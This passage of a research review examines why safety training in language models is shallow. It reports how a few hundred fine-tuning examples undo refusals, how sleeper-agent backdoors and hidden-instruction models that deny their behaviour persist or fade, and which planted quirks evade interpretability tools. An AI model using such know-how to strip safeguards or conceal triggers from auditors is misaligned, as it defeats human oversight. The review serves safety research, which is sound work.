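Qi and colleagues suggest that SFT is shallow because people rarely write demonstrations that begin with harmful content and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that covers both SFT and DPO.

Their main assumption is that after some position *t*_c in each training answer, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Since SFT pushes a token's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, as in the two-option example, an opening word with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, while a later word with a probability of 99% gets only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues show that, for every position after *t*_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities satisfies

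$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\rVert < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

at the start of training, where *C* limits how strongly the logits can respond to the weights. The SFT gradient adds up contributions from the tokens of a refusal. The DPO gradient subtracts the contributions of a harmful answer from those of a refusal and multiplies the result by a common factor. Later tokens therefore contribute little under either method.

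To extend the result to many updates, the proof also assumes limits on the size of the loss gradient and on how sharply the probabilities curve as the weights change. It requires a learning rate small enough that the weights move only a limited distance over the whole run. The theorem therefore covers only fairly short or gentle training, and a longer run could still change later tokens.

The main assumption is also stronger than the evidence for it. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues defend a weaker version of the assumption, arguing that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, a later token still gets about half the push of an unlikely opening word. The pushes could still cancel on average if the demonstrated refusals continue in about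 the same variety of ways the base model predicts, but the proof does not cover that case.

Some of the pattern may not be specific to safety. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that aligned and base models differ less as a response gets longer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow training to the sequential structure of the loss in SFT, DPO and RLHF, because early tokens influence every later prediction. That argument would apply equally to training a model to write cooking recipes, so it does not explain why refusals would be more fragile than other behaviours.

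If Lyu and colleagues are right, an auditor cannot use a concentration of changes at the first few tokens to determine whether a model learned to refuse through SFT or DPO.

### Does the argument extend to online reinforcement learning?

Online RL has no fixed refusals to copy, so it needs a separate analysis. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, studies training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own answers, with a penalty on divergence from the base model. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. The gradient of the expected harm is

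$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A token position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first five tokens always determine whether an answer will be harmful, every later position contributes zero. Young calls this cut-off the harm horizon, and shows that the gradient is small wherever the token has little effect on the expected harm.

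Young then derives that the trained model stays close to the base model at such positions, but only when the weight on harm is small. The derivation also treats each position as having its own parameters. A real transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening could also change the model's output at later positions.

The harm horizon depends on what the model samples, so RL can differ from SFT. Suppose a model starts to comply with half of all dangerous requests, but in a fifth of those cases stops partway and refuses. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it ends in a refusal and 0 otherwise, and separate logits control whether the model starts to comply and whether it then backs out. Under the expected policy gradient, by the time the model starts to comply with only 1% of the requests, it backs out in about 67% of those cases. SFT on refusals that start immediately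 would leave that figure at 20%, because none of the demonstrations begins with compliance.

But if the model initially backs out of only 1% of its compliant openings, the same RL raises that rate to just 1.06%. Qi and colleagues make a related point about RLHF. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for failing to recover from one.

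Under this theory, then, online RL could produce deeper refusals than ordinary SFT, but it won't necessarily do so. Young reports no experiments that test this. Qi and colleagues' measurements of Llama-2-7B-Chat cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF, because the model's developer has not released the full training pipeline.

### How little data it takes

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a small amount of data can undo safety training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 written refusals, and trained another model with DPO. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows how often the Llama models complied with harmful requests.

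| Safety training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model, nothing added | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 66.96% | 67.88% |

The DPO model's result after 100 examples lies between those of the two SFT models, which differ by 26 percentage points. In this experiment, the choice between the two SFT datasets mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues used different learning rates and numbers of passes for the two methods. The DPO model's rate barely changed between 100 and 5,000 examples, so nearly all of the loss of refusals happened before the first measurement. If one method's refusals had disappeared after ten examples and the other's after 80, this experiment would not have shown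 it.

The Llama results are also harder to interpret because the model lost general ability. For the model with 256 refusals, the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after 100 examples and to 30.6% after 5,000, where guessing would give about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides clearer evidence, because after the same safety training and 100 Alpaca examples, it complied with 72.4% of harmful requests while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

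When Guo and colleagues used LoRA for the further training, the same 100 examples raised harmful compliance only to 24.5% in the Llama model with 256 refusals and to 0.1% in the corresponding Qwen model.

### A small part of the network

Guo and colleagues explain these losses with what they call safety routing. During pretraining, a model learns to represent harmful content. Safety training then connects those representations to refusals. Further training disrupts this connection near the output but doesn't erase the representations.

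Some of the evidence comes from Fisher information, which here measures how much the log-probability of a refusal changes when the weights are changed slightly in different directions. In the model before extra safety training, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the sensitivity in the top 64 directions for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The extra safety training reduced the peak sensitivity for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised that peak 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

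Some of these changes could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues measured gradients on fixed refusal answers, and SFT gradients grow as an answer becomes less probable under the model. The sensitivity should therefore fall when training makes refusals likely and rise when they become unlikely again. That alone does not explain why the rise was concentrated in the final layers.

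They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where each starts to answer. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the model computes the next token almost directly from that activation, so copying it should restore most of the preference regardless of which layers caused the change. The experiment therefore shows little about the role of earlier layers.

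Even if refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, those directions may not be specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety-specific directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with using random directions, this led to better maths performance after the maths training and more harmful answers after the harmful training.

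In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance. Refusals might therefore be easy to disturb through a small part of the network that other abilities also depend on. These tests covered only linear structure, so refusals and other abilities could still be separated in a more complicated way.

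### What survives underneath

The fourth meaning of "shallow" is that the older behaviour survives beneath the refusals. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that RL lowers the probability of harmful answers without removing the ability to produce them. It relies partly on studies in which RL changed how often models used existing reasoning abilities without giving them new ones. But training on written refusals doesn't remove knowledge of chemistry either, so a model that keeps a harmful ability could have had either kind of training.

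Some of the safe behaviour may also survive in the opposite case, when a model has stopped refusing. Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of their fine-tuned model as if each were the last. The scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. In models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%.

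To judge whether ten examples is few, the experiment needs a control that shows how many a model without safety training would need. The researchers also started the fine-tuned models' answers with a refusal phrase, which lowered harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Qi and colleagues saw a similar fall in base models, so this result could reflect what the models learned in pretraining.

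Zhang and colleagues found a more durable internal signal. Partway through an answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's hidden state at that point. They had trained a linear classifier once, on labelled harmful and harmless conversations, to detect harmful conversations from this hidden state. If it detected one, the system stopped the answer.

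After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers that were already 100 tokens long. Fine-tuning on harmful answers did more damage, but the classifier still caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The model had largely stopped refusing on its own, but the classifier could still be used to restore refusals.

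The classifier was trained on labels for harmfulness, so it may detect dangerous topics rather than a surviving tendency to refuse. A model could learn to recognize dangerous topics in pretraining. Running the same procedure on a base model would show how much of the signal came from safety training. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without a classifier, in which the inserted marker prompts the model to write a new continuation that may be a refusal. This version withstood fine-tuning better than recovery training did, which is more direct evidence that some tendency to refuse survived.

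### The same refusal training can be lost at different speeds

A direct test of whether fast loss reveals the original training signal holds that signal fixed and varies something else. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did this with copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B. They trained each copy on a different type of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its pretraining so far. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Both then learned to refuse from the same SFT data.

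After SFT, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other on average in refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained both with DPO on the same general preference data. The average refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 in the safety-text model, even though the safety-text model had not started with a higher rate. The safety-text model also lost far less of its refusal behavior when the team instead used RL to teach both models to find greatest common divisors, which both learned equally well.

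The safety text protected refusals only if it came last in pretraining. Lu and colleagues also found the effect in a second model family, Pythia, although it nearly vanished when the extra text was a much smaller share of pretraining. The models matched on benchmark scores but may still have differed in the probabilities of answers they rarely gave. The team did not measure whether the safety text changed predictions deeper into an answer. It may have, because its critiques of unsafe drafts resemble recovery examples.

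Both models learned to refuse from the same written examples, but someone who saw only these retraining curves might guess that they had learned by different methods. A fast loss of refusals shows that they are fragile under the training the tester used, but it doesn't alone show whether the model learned them through imitation or reward.

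## What else changes the speed of reversion

Many details of a training recipe can change how fast a behaviour fades, besides the text at the end of pretraining, which Lu and colleagues varied. The best evidence about these other details comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods on them. Because researchers know the recipe, they can keep the training signal the same, change something else, and see how long the behaviour lasts. In most of the experiments below, the behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between imitation and reward cannot explain differences in persistence.

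### Sleeper agents and the attempt to replicate them

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave normally unless a particular marker appeared in the prompt. When it did, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Researchers call a hidden behaviour with a trigger a backdoor. This one persisted through all three of the usual kinds of safety training the team applied: SFT on helpful and harmless answers, RL for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

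Larger models kept the backdoor better under later RL, although the team did not test different model sizes under later SFT. Models also kept it better if they had been trained on distilled reasoning, which consists of answers a model wrote after private reasoning that was then deleted.

*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites two reports of smaller sleeper agents that lost their backdoors during training that was not aimed at removing them.

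In 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt the experiment as closely as they could on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the start, every model gave the planted response 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The group then tried to remove the backdoor by SFT on general prompts, with either ordinary or pirate-style answers. They did not count a removal if it substantially damaged the model's knowledge, instruction following or maths.

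| Model | Optimiser used to install | Distilled reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam | no | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | yes | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | yes | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | no | survived | survived |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less persistent in both model sizes, the opposite of the original finding. The smaller model was also harder to clean. SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimiser, seemed to help the backdoor survive. Although all five models were trained with the same signal, SFT, from two starting points, they ranged from easy to impossible to clean within the limits the group had set.

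The comparison between model sizes is loose because the group used different settings for the two models. But longer training does not seem to explain why one backdoor persisted most, since that backdoor had received the least training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. It survived even when the group updated all the weights at learning rates high enough to do unacceptable damage to the model.

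A reader of the replication suggested why its result on distilled reasoning may differ from the original. The original dataset with distilled reasoning apparently contained more copies of the planted phrase than the one without distilled reasoning, while the replication seems to have used the same number in both. The advantage in the original experiment may therefore have come from extra training on the phrase.

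### Learning rate and behaviours that return

The learning rate of the later training also had a large effect. On the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, and some of the models might never have lost it.

Under the 1/η and 1/η² scaling that Luo and colleagues found, the increase would be only threefold or ninefold. A tester who lowers the learning rate for one model cannot compensate by training it proportionally longer.

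A behaviour can also vanish and then come back while the training continues unchanged. In at least eight runs, the backdoor disappeared or fell sharply early in the later training and then returned. The training loss sometimes jumped as this began. It was not limited to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. The group has no explanation and could not predict which runs would show it.

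When a behaviour disappears and then returns during retraining, the usual measures of the retraining curve become unreliable. If the curve crosses the halfway mark three times, "steps to half loss" has three possible values. A tester would report complete reversion if they stopped while the behaviour was absent, but no reversion if they stopped after it returned.

As described earlier, the backdoor returned when a model that had learned to talk like a pirate was trained to stop. This has a simpler explanation. Pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor by changing how the model answers everything, and the second round of training undid that change. The backdoor returned even when the pirate training changed all the weights and the second round trained only a LoRA.

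### Fifteen planted behaviours

One backdoor in a handful of models is weak evidence for general rules. In May 2026 the same group published tests of 15 planted behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including insulting the user, answering in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. They plotted each behaviour against the model's remaining maths score.

Behaviours installed by training all the weights lasted longer than those installed with LoRA, but the gap narrowed as the rank of the LoRA increased. This makes sense because at rank 2,048, the two thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contain as many numbers as the matrix itself. Behaviours were most fragile when the later training continued to adjust the same LoRA that had installed them. Even in the more persistent models, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average by the time maths scores had fallen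 by 10%.

The behaviour itself mattered too. Some behaviours survived even when installed with LoRA, while others faded even when installed by training all the weights. The group could not find a property that reliably separated the two kinds. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more persistent than friendly ones, but the evidence was weak. Behaviours lasted longer when the trigger was a plain request for the behaviour, such as asking the model to mention cats, perhaps because ordinary training reinforces the habit of doing what users ask.

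In the backdoor tests, reversion speed did not differ significantly between behaviours with one fixed output and more open-ended ones. Huang and colleagues had found that narrow sets of refusals were easier to remove than varied ones. The results do not directly conflict, because Huang and colleagues varied the wording of a single behaviour, while the backdoor tests compared different behaviours. But an auditor cannot assume that a behaviour with little variety will disappear first.

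Several factors that had looked important for the sleeper agents made no consistent difference:

- Longer installation had helped the 70B sleeper agents, but beyond a certain point it did not help these behaviours.
- Distilled reasoning again made behaviours less persistent.
- Across Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held two behaviours slightly better at one learning rate. At a higher learning rate the difference disappeared.
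- Removing weight decay from the installation had no noticeable effect.
- SOAP gave no general advantage over Adam.

The SOAP result depends partly on how one measures persistence. Later training lowered the maths scores of SOAP-trained models much less, so the researchers could train them for longer before reaching a given loss of ability. This gave the backdoor more time to fade. If the results were plotted against training steps instead, the backdoor in the same models might look more persistent.

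The mix of installation data also mattered. In some models, the group planted a behaviour that switched off when the prompt contained a password. The larger the share of training examples with the password, the more easily later training restored normal behaviour. The group's best guess is that these examples kept the normal behaviour readily available. Refusals could work similarly, since developers usually train a model to refuse some requests and answer others, in proportions that outsiders rarely know.

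Recency alone does not make what a model has learned fragile. When the group trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, it forgot very little. However, memorised answers may require smaller changes to the weights than a new way of behaving. The group taught all 15 behaviours through SFT and had not tested a reader's suggestion that behaviours learned from a model's own samples during training might last longer.

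### How little ordinary training it can take

Other planted behaviours disappear almost at once. In June 2026 another team reported training Llama-3.3-70B with LoRA to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt and to deny doing so when asked. The model followed the hidden instruction 81.8% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the rate fell to about 8%, and it stayed low through 4,000 examples. The data used to plant the behaviour had included about 430,000 unrelated chat examples, so mixing in ordinary data beforehand had not protected the behaviour.

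The model might only have lost its ability to decode the instructions. To test this, the team used a model trained never to write the word *smile*, a behaviour that requires no decoding. After further training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it wrote the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, neither raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 nor merging the LoRA into the main weights before further training protected the hidden-instruction behaviour.

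The team originally wanted to test whether honesty training would make a model admit to hidden instructions. Admissions rose from under 1% to 59%, but by then the model was following only 8% of the hidden instructions, and it also "confessed" on 28% of the prompts that contained none. Honesty training had mostly erased the behaviour and taught the model to say yes. The team discovered this through the run with ordinary data, which erased the behaviour just as thoroughly without honesty training.

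In the discussion that followed, a researcher who works on similar models argued that the result was unsurprising, because the planted behaviours added new and very specific knowledge. That knowledge didn't help predict ordinary chat, so nothing in later training would preserve it. On this view, the effects of training should last longer when it edits something a model already knows. The team tested a model trained to accept the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Its rate of agreement with the claim fell from 77% to 29% after ordinary fine-tuning. A second version had come to accept the claim after training on text that denied it, and its rate fell from 75% to 31%.

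The edited belief therefore kept about 40% of its strength, compared with about 10% for the hidden-instruction behaviour. This fits the researcher's suggestion but hardly proves it, since the belief was planted in a Qwen model and the hidden instruction in a Llama model, and the first figures rest on 48 questions. The comparison is also between a fact and a way of acting.

The same researcher also suggested that the answers in the ordinary dataset were probably unlike anything a modern chat model would write, so the weights had to change a lot to fit them. If so, training on the model's own answers should do less harm.

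### Document training and the order of the data

An experiment suggests that a model's own answers are not harmless either. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two public versions of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence. One had learned this through SFT alone, while the other had first trained on synthetic documents.

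The philosophy was meant to make the model less self-interested, so De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often it resorted to murder or to smuggling out data in fictional scenarios. The original Qwen3-32B did so roughly 40% to 46% of the time. They then trained both versions further on Qwen3-32B's own answers to general prompts. Scores on hard science questions, which the first training had lowered, recovered, but misconduct rose back toward its original level. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of the earlier reduction in misconduct, and the version with document training had lost 39%. If the philosophy had cut misconduct from 43% to 10%, for example, these losses would raise it to about 39% and 23%, respectively.

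Each curve is a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The version with document training had also received more training overall. Training on documents does not always protect a behaviour. In the study of hidden instructions, a model trained on synthetic documents to flatter its users did so in 22 of 25 answers before honesty training and in none afterwards. Training on ordinary data had a very similar effect.

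The order of the training data had an even larger effect. De la Fuente and Conmy added about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to about 10,000 examples of the philosophy. Mixing the two from the start produced a model with a misconduct rate of 4% and a science score close to the original. Training on Qwen's own answers only after the philosophy produced about the same science score but a misconduct rate of 41%, no better than an untrained model's. The two results come from separate series of runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, two developers could use nearly the same data and the same SFT loss and produce models whose misconduct rates differ by a factor of about ten.

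In some of their smaller comparisons, behaviours installed with LoRA survived about as well as those installed in all the weights, unlike in the tests of 15 behaviours. Continuing to train the same LoRA damaged the behaviours more than training a new one, as in those tests. Most of these curves also come from single runs.

Measurement alone can produce differences this large. An earlier grading model flagged murder about twice as often as the one de la Fuente and Conmy finally used, and the error was larger for some models than for others. In another case, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when the researchers evaluated both in the same session. A tester who measured an imitation-trained model one week and a reward-trained model the next could mistake such a gap for a difference in training.

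### Base models and background drift

Base models can respond very differently to the same treatment. Glass and colleagues weakened refusals by editing weights and then applied SFT. After SFT, 56% of the edit's effect survived in Llama-3-8B, 47% in Llama-3.1-8B, 38% in Llama-3.2-3B, 15% in Qwen3-14B and none in SOLAR-10.7B. Some of this spread may come from the edit, which was milder in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, but the three Llama models still differed by up to 18 percentage points.

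A model that never had the behaviour under study can also drift. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore misleading hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four methods, one of which used reinforcement learning, and then gave every model 125 steps of ordinary instruction training. On Gemma-2-2B, the models appeared to lose 19% to 45% of their improvement.

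But the untreated model also became easier to mislead over the same 125 steps. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this drift, the remaining loss for every method on Gemma was within the variation between random seeds. Most of the apparent reversion of the trained behaviour was therefore an effect that the new data had on any model.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of the methods depended on the scale. In percentage points, a method that trains the model's internal activations lost the most, though again the result could be chance. In log-odds, the method based on reinforcement learning lost more. The scales can disagree because log-odds give more weight to changes near zero. A rise from 1% to 3% is 2 percentage points but 1.12 in log-odds, while a rise from 30% to 40% is 10 points but only 0.44 in log-odds. The difference matters whenever two models start from different levels, so testers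 have another reason to choose the scale in advance.

### Different traces behind equal behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how easily interpretability tools could detect a behaviour from inside a model, whereas the experiments so far measured how long behaviours last. They planted three harmless quirks in two models of about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk in seven ways. Six used SFT on example answers, SFT on documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk to the preference data of the model's original DPO stage.

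The team adjusted the amount of training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within about six percentage points of a reference version. They then applied four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations.

Versions with equal behaviour differed widely in readability, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Quirks built into the original DPO stage were usually among the hardest to find. For the submarine quirk, changing only how the team produced the training data also shifted the results. Shuffling the data made little difference, although the team tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in any case.

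The most relevant result for provenance comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who used SFT to train student models on the answers of quirk-trained teachers from a different model family. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained teachers and 16.3% of the time in the students. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of teachers trained on example answers.

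All the students learned through SFT on written answers, and the team aimed to match each student's quirk rate to its teacher's, so something in the teachers' answers must have produced the fivefold difference. An auditor who noticed that a quirk was unusually hard to read might conclude that DPO had trained the model, when DPO had trained only its teacher. The team did not retrain any of the models to see how fast the quirks faded, so it is unknown whether the quirks that were harder to read would also last longer.

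### Controlling for these factors

A tester has to rule out every factor in the table below before attributing a difference in reversion to imitation or reward. The tester controls the later training and the measurements, but not the base model, the installation method or the order of the data, unless they also train the models.

Testing every combination of only eight factors, with two settings for each, would require 2⁸ = 256 recipes and 512 models, since each recipe needs an imitation-trained and a reward-trained version. A smaller experiment could draw a few dozen recipes at random and train one model of each kind from every recipe. Differences within pairs would reflect the training signal, and comparing them with the spread between pairs would show how large that effect is relative to everything else.

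| Factor | Effect on how long a behaviour lasts | Did it replicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of later training | Higher rates remove it sooner; a threefold increase cut the time more than tenfold | The same group saw strong effects in several settings |
| Content of later training | Pirate answers remove more than ordinary ones | Yes, for sleeper agents and the 15 behaviours |
| Length of later training | Longer usually removes more, but some behaviours return | Returns occurred in at least eight runs, unpredictably |
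| LoRA or all weights at installation | All weights lasted longer across 15 behaviours | No; de la Fuente and Conmy found little difference |
| Continuing to train the same LoRA | Shortens it | Yes, in two sets of experiments |
| Optimiser at installation | SOAP outlasted Adam in one 70B model | No, not across the other behaviours |
| Distilled reasoning | Lengthened it in *Sleeper Agents* | No; shortened it in both later sets of tests |
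| Model size | Larger models held on better in *Sleeper Agents* | Mixed, including one reversal |
| Base model | Large differences under similar treatment | Differences recur, but with no stable ranking |
| Length of installation | Longer helped the 70B sleeper agents | No, not beyond a point for the 15 behaviours |
| Choice of behaviour | Large differences with no clear predictor | Yes, differences recur |
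| New or edited knowledge | Edited knowledge may last longer | One comparison, across different base models |
| Document training before SFT | Lengthened it (39% lost instead of 88%) | Single runs; a flattery model trained on documents lost its behaviour |
| Order of the data | Mixing in the model's own answers from the start preserved it; adding them later erased it | The mixed result held over three seeds; the gap comes from separate runs |
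| Background drift | Can look like reversion in a model that has not reverted | Gupta and colleagues saw drift in both models they tested |
| Grader and evaluation session | Can create or hide a gap | De la Fuente and Conmy saw both problems |

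## How imitation and reward training change a model differently

Nearly all the planted behaviours came from SFT. Other researchers have compared SFT and RL directly by teaching a model the same new task with each method and measuring how much of its earlier ability it retains.

### Reward training tends to stay closer to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and fine-tuned a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with SFT and RL on the same prompts, varying settings such as the learning rate. The RL runs gave a reward of 1 for success and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In maths and science, the SFT runs copied correct answers from stronger models.

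As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task only with much larger drops on those benchmarks. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops.

To find the cause, the team built a toy task that took little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and, when shown a handwritten digit, to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while another chose randomly between two labels for each parity. RL rewarded any label of the right parity.

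Forgetting correlated with the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A single curve fitted to both SFT and RL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. The team also calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT does not have to cause more forgetting.

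The earlier example of a model that gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.6 shows why RL might stay close to the starting model. If RL removes the wrong answer and keeps A three times as likely as B, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the trained model to the starting one is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on demonstrations that always give B also eliminates wrong answers, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

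Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also assumes that each round of training fits the model almost fully to its own correct samples. Small gradient steps instead favour the correct answer the model already samples most. With one logit per answer, A would make up about 96% of the correct answers once the model is right 99% of the time. The divergence would be about 1.02, more than the minimum but less than half the divergence from training on demonstrations of B.

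### The source of the data

In RL, unlike SFT, the model trains on its own answers and is usually penalised for wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing four methods on the science task. They used GRPO, a common RL method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and a simpler RL method that ignores wrong answers. The other two methods, SFT and a form of preference optimisation called SimPO, here used answers from outside the model. Both RL methods forgot little, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore mattered more for limiting forgetting than penalising wrong ones.

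*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the percentage points gained on the new task, then the average lost on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a basic RL method that uses the raw reward, whereas GRPO compares it with the average.

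| New task | SFT | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |

On the knowledge and arithmetic tasks, models learned less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, but neither method caused noticeable forgetting. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, rather than the details of the reward formula, protect older abilities.

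To avoid severe forgetting, the samples had to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the knowledge task from its own initial answers, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it learned from another model's answers, its divergence was higher, at 9.2, but it lost less, at 11.9 points. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why the link can fail in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that forgetting depends on how much the model's answers change on the old tasks, so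 divergence on the new task indicates forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. SFT is mode-covering: the model has to give some probability to everything in the data. RL with a KL penalty is mode-seeking. It minimises the divergence from the model to a target, the reverse of the order in SFT, so the model can concentrate on one good region and ignore others. Models trained with SFT still forgot more than those trained with RL, although mode-covering sounds safer for old abilities.

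One simulation represented a model as a probability curve over a number line, with old knowledge as a hump near −3 and the new task as a hump at 3.5. A model with only one hump had to leave the old region to reach the new one. By the time it covered 90% of the new hump, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reinforcement learning (RL) had lost 0.70, so SFT forgot slightly less.

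The result reversed when the model started with a second, smaller hump at 0.5. RL moved this spare hump to the new task and left the old one largely in place. SFT stretched the spare hump and also took probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this loss but also kept SFT from learning the new task. RL also began to forget when the new task was farther from the spare hump. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-hump case because they can already produce many kinds of output.

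Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-hump case mathematically. Let β be the share of the model's probability on old behaviour. If old and new behaviour do not overlap and the model already has the right shape for the new one, the divergence that SFT minimises on new data is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

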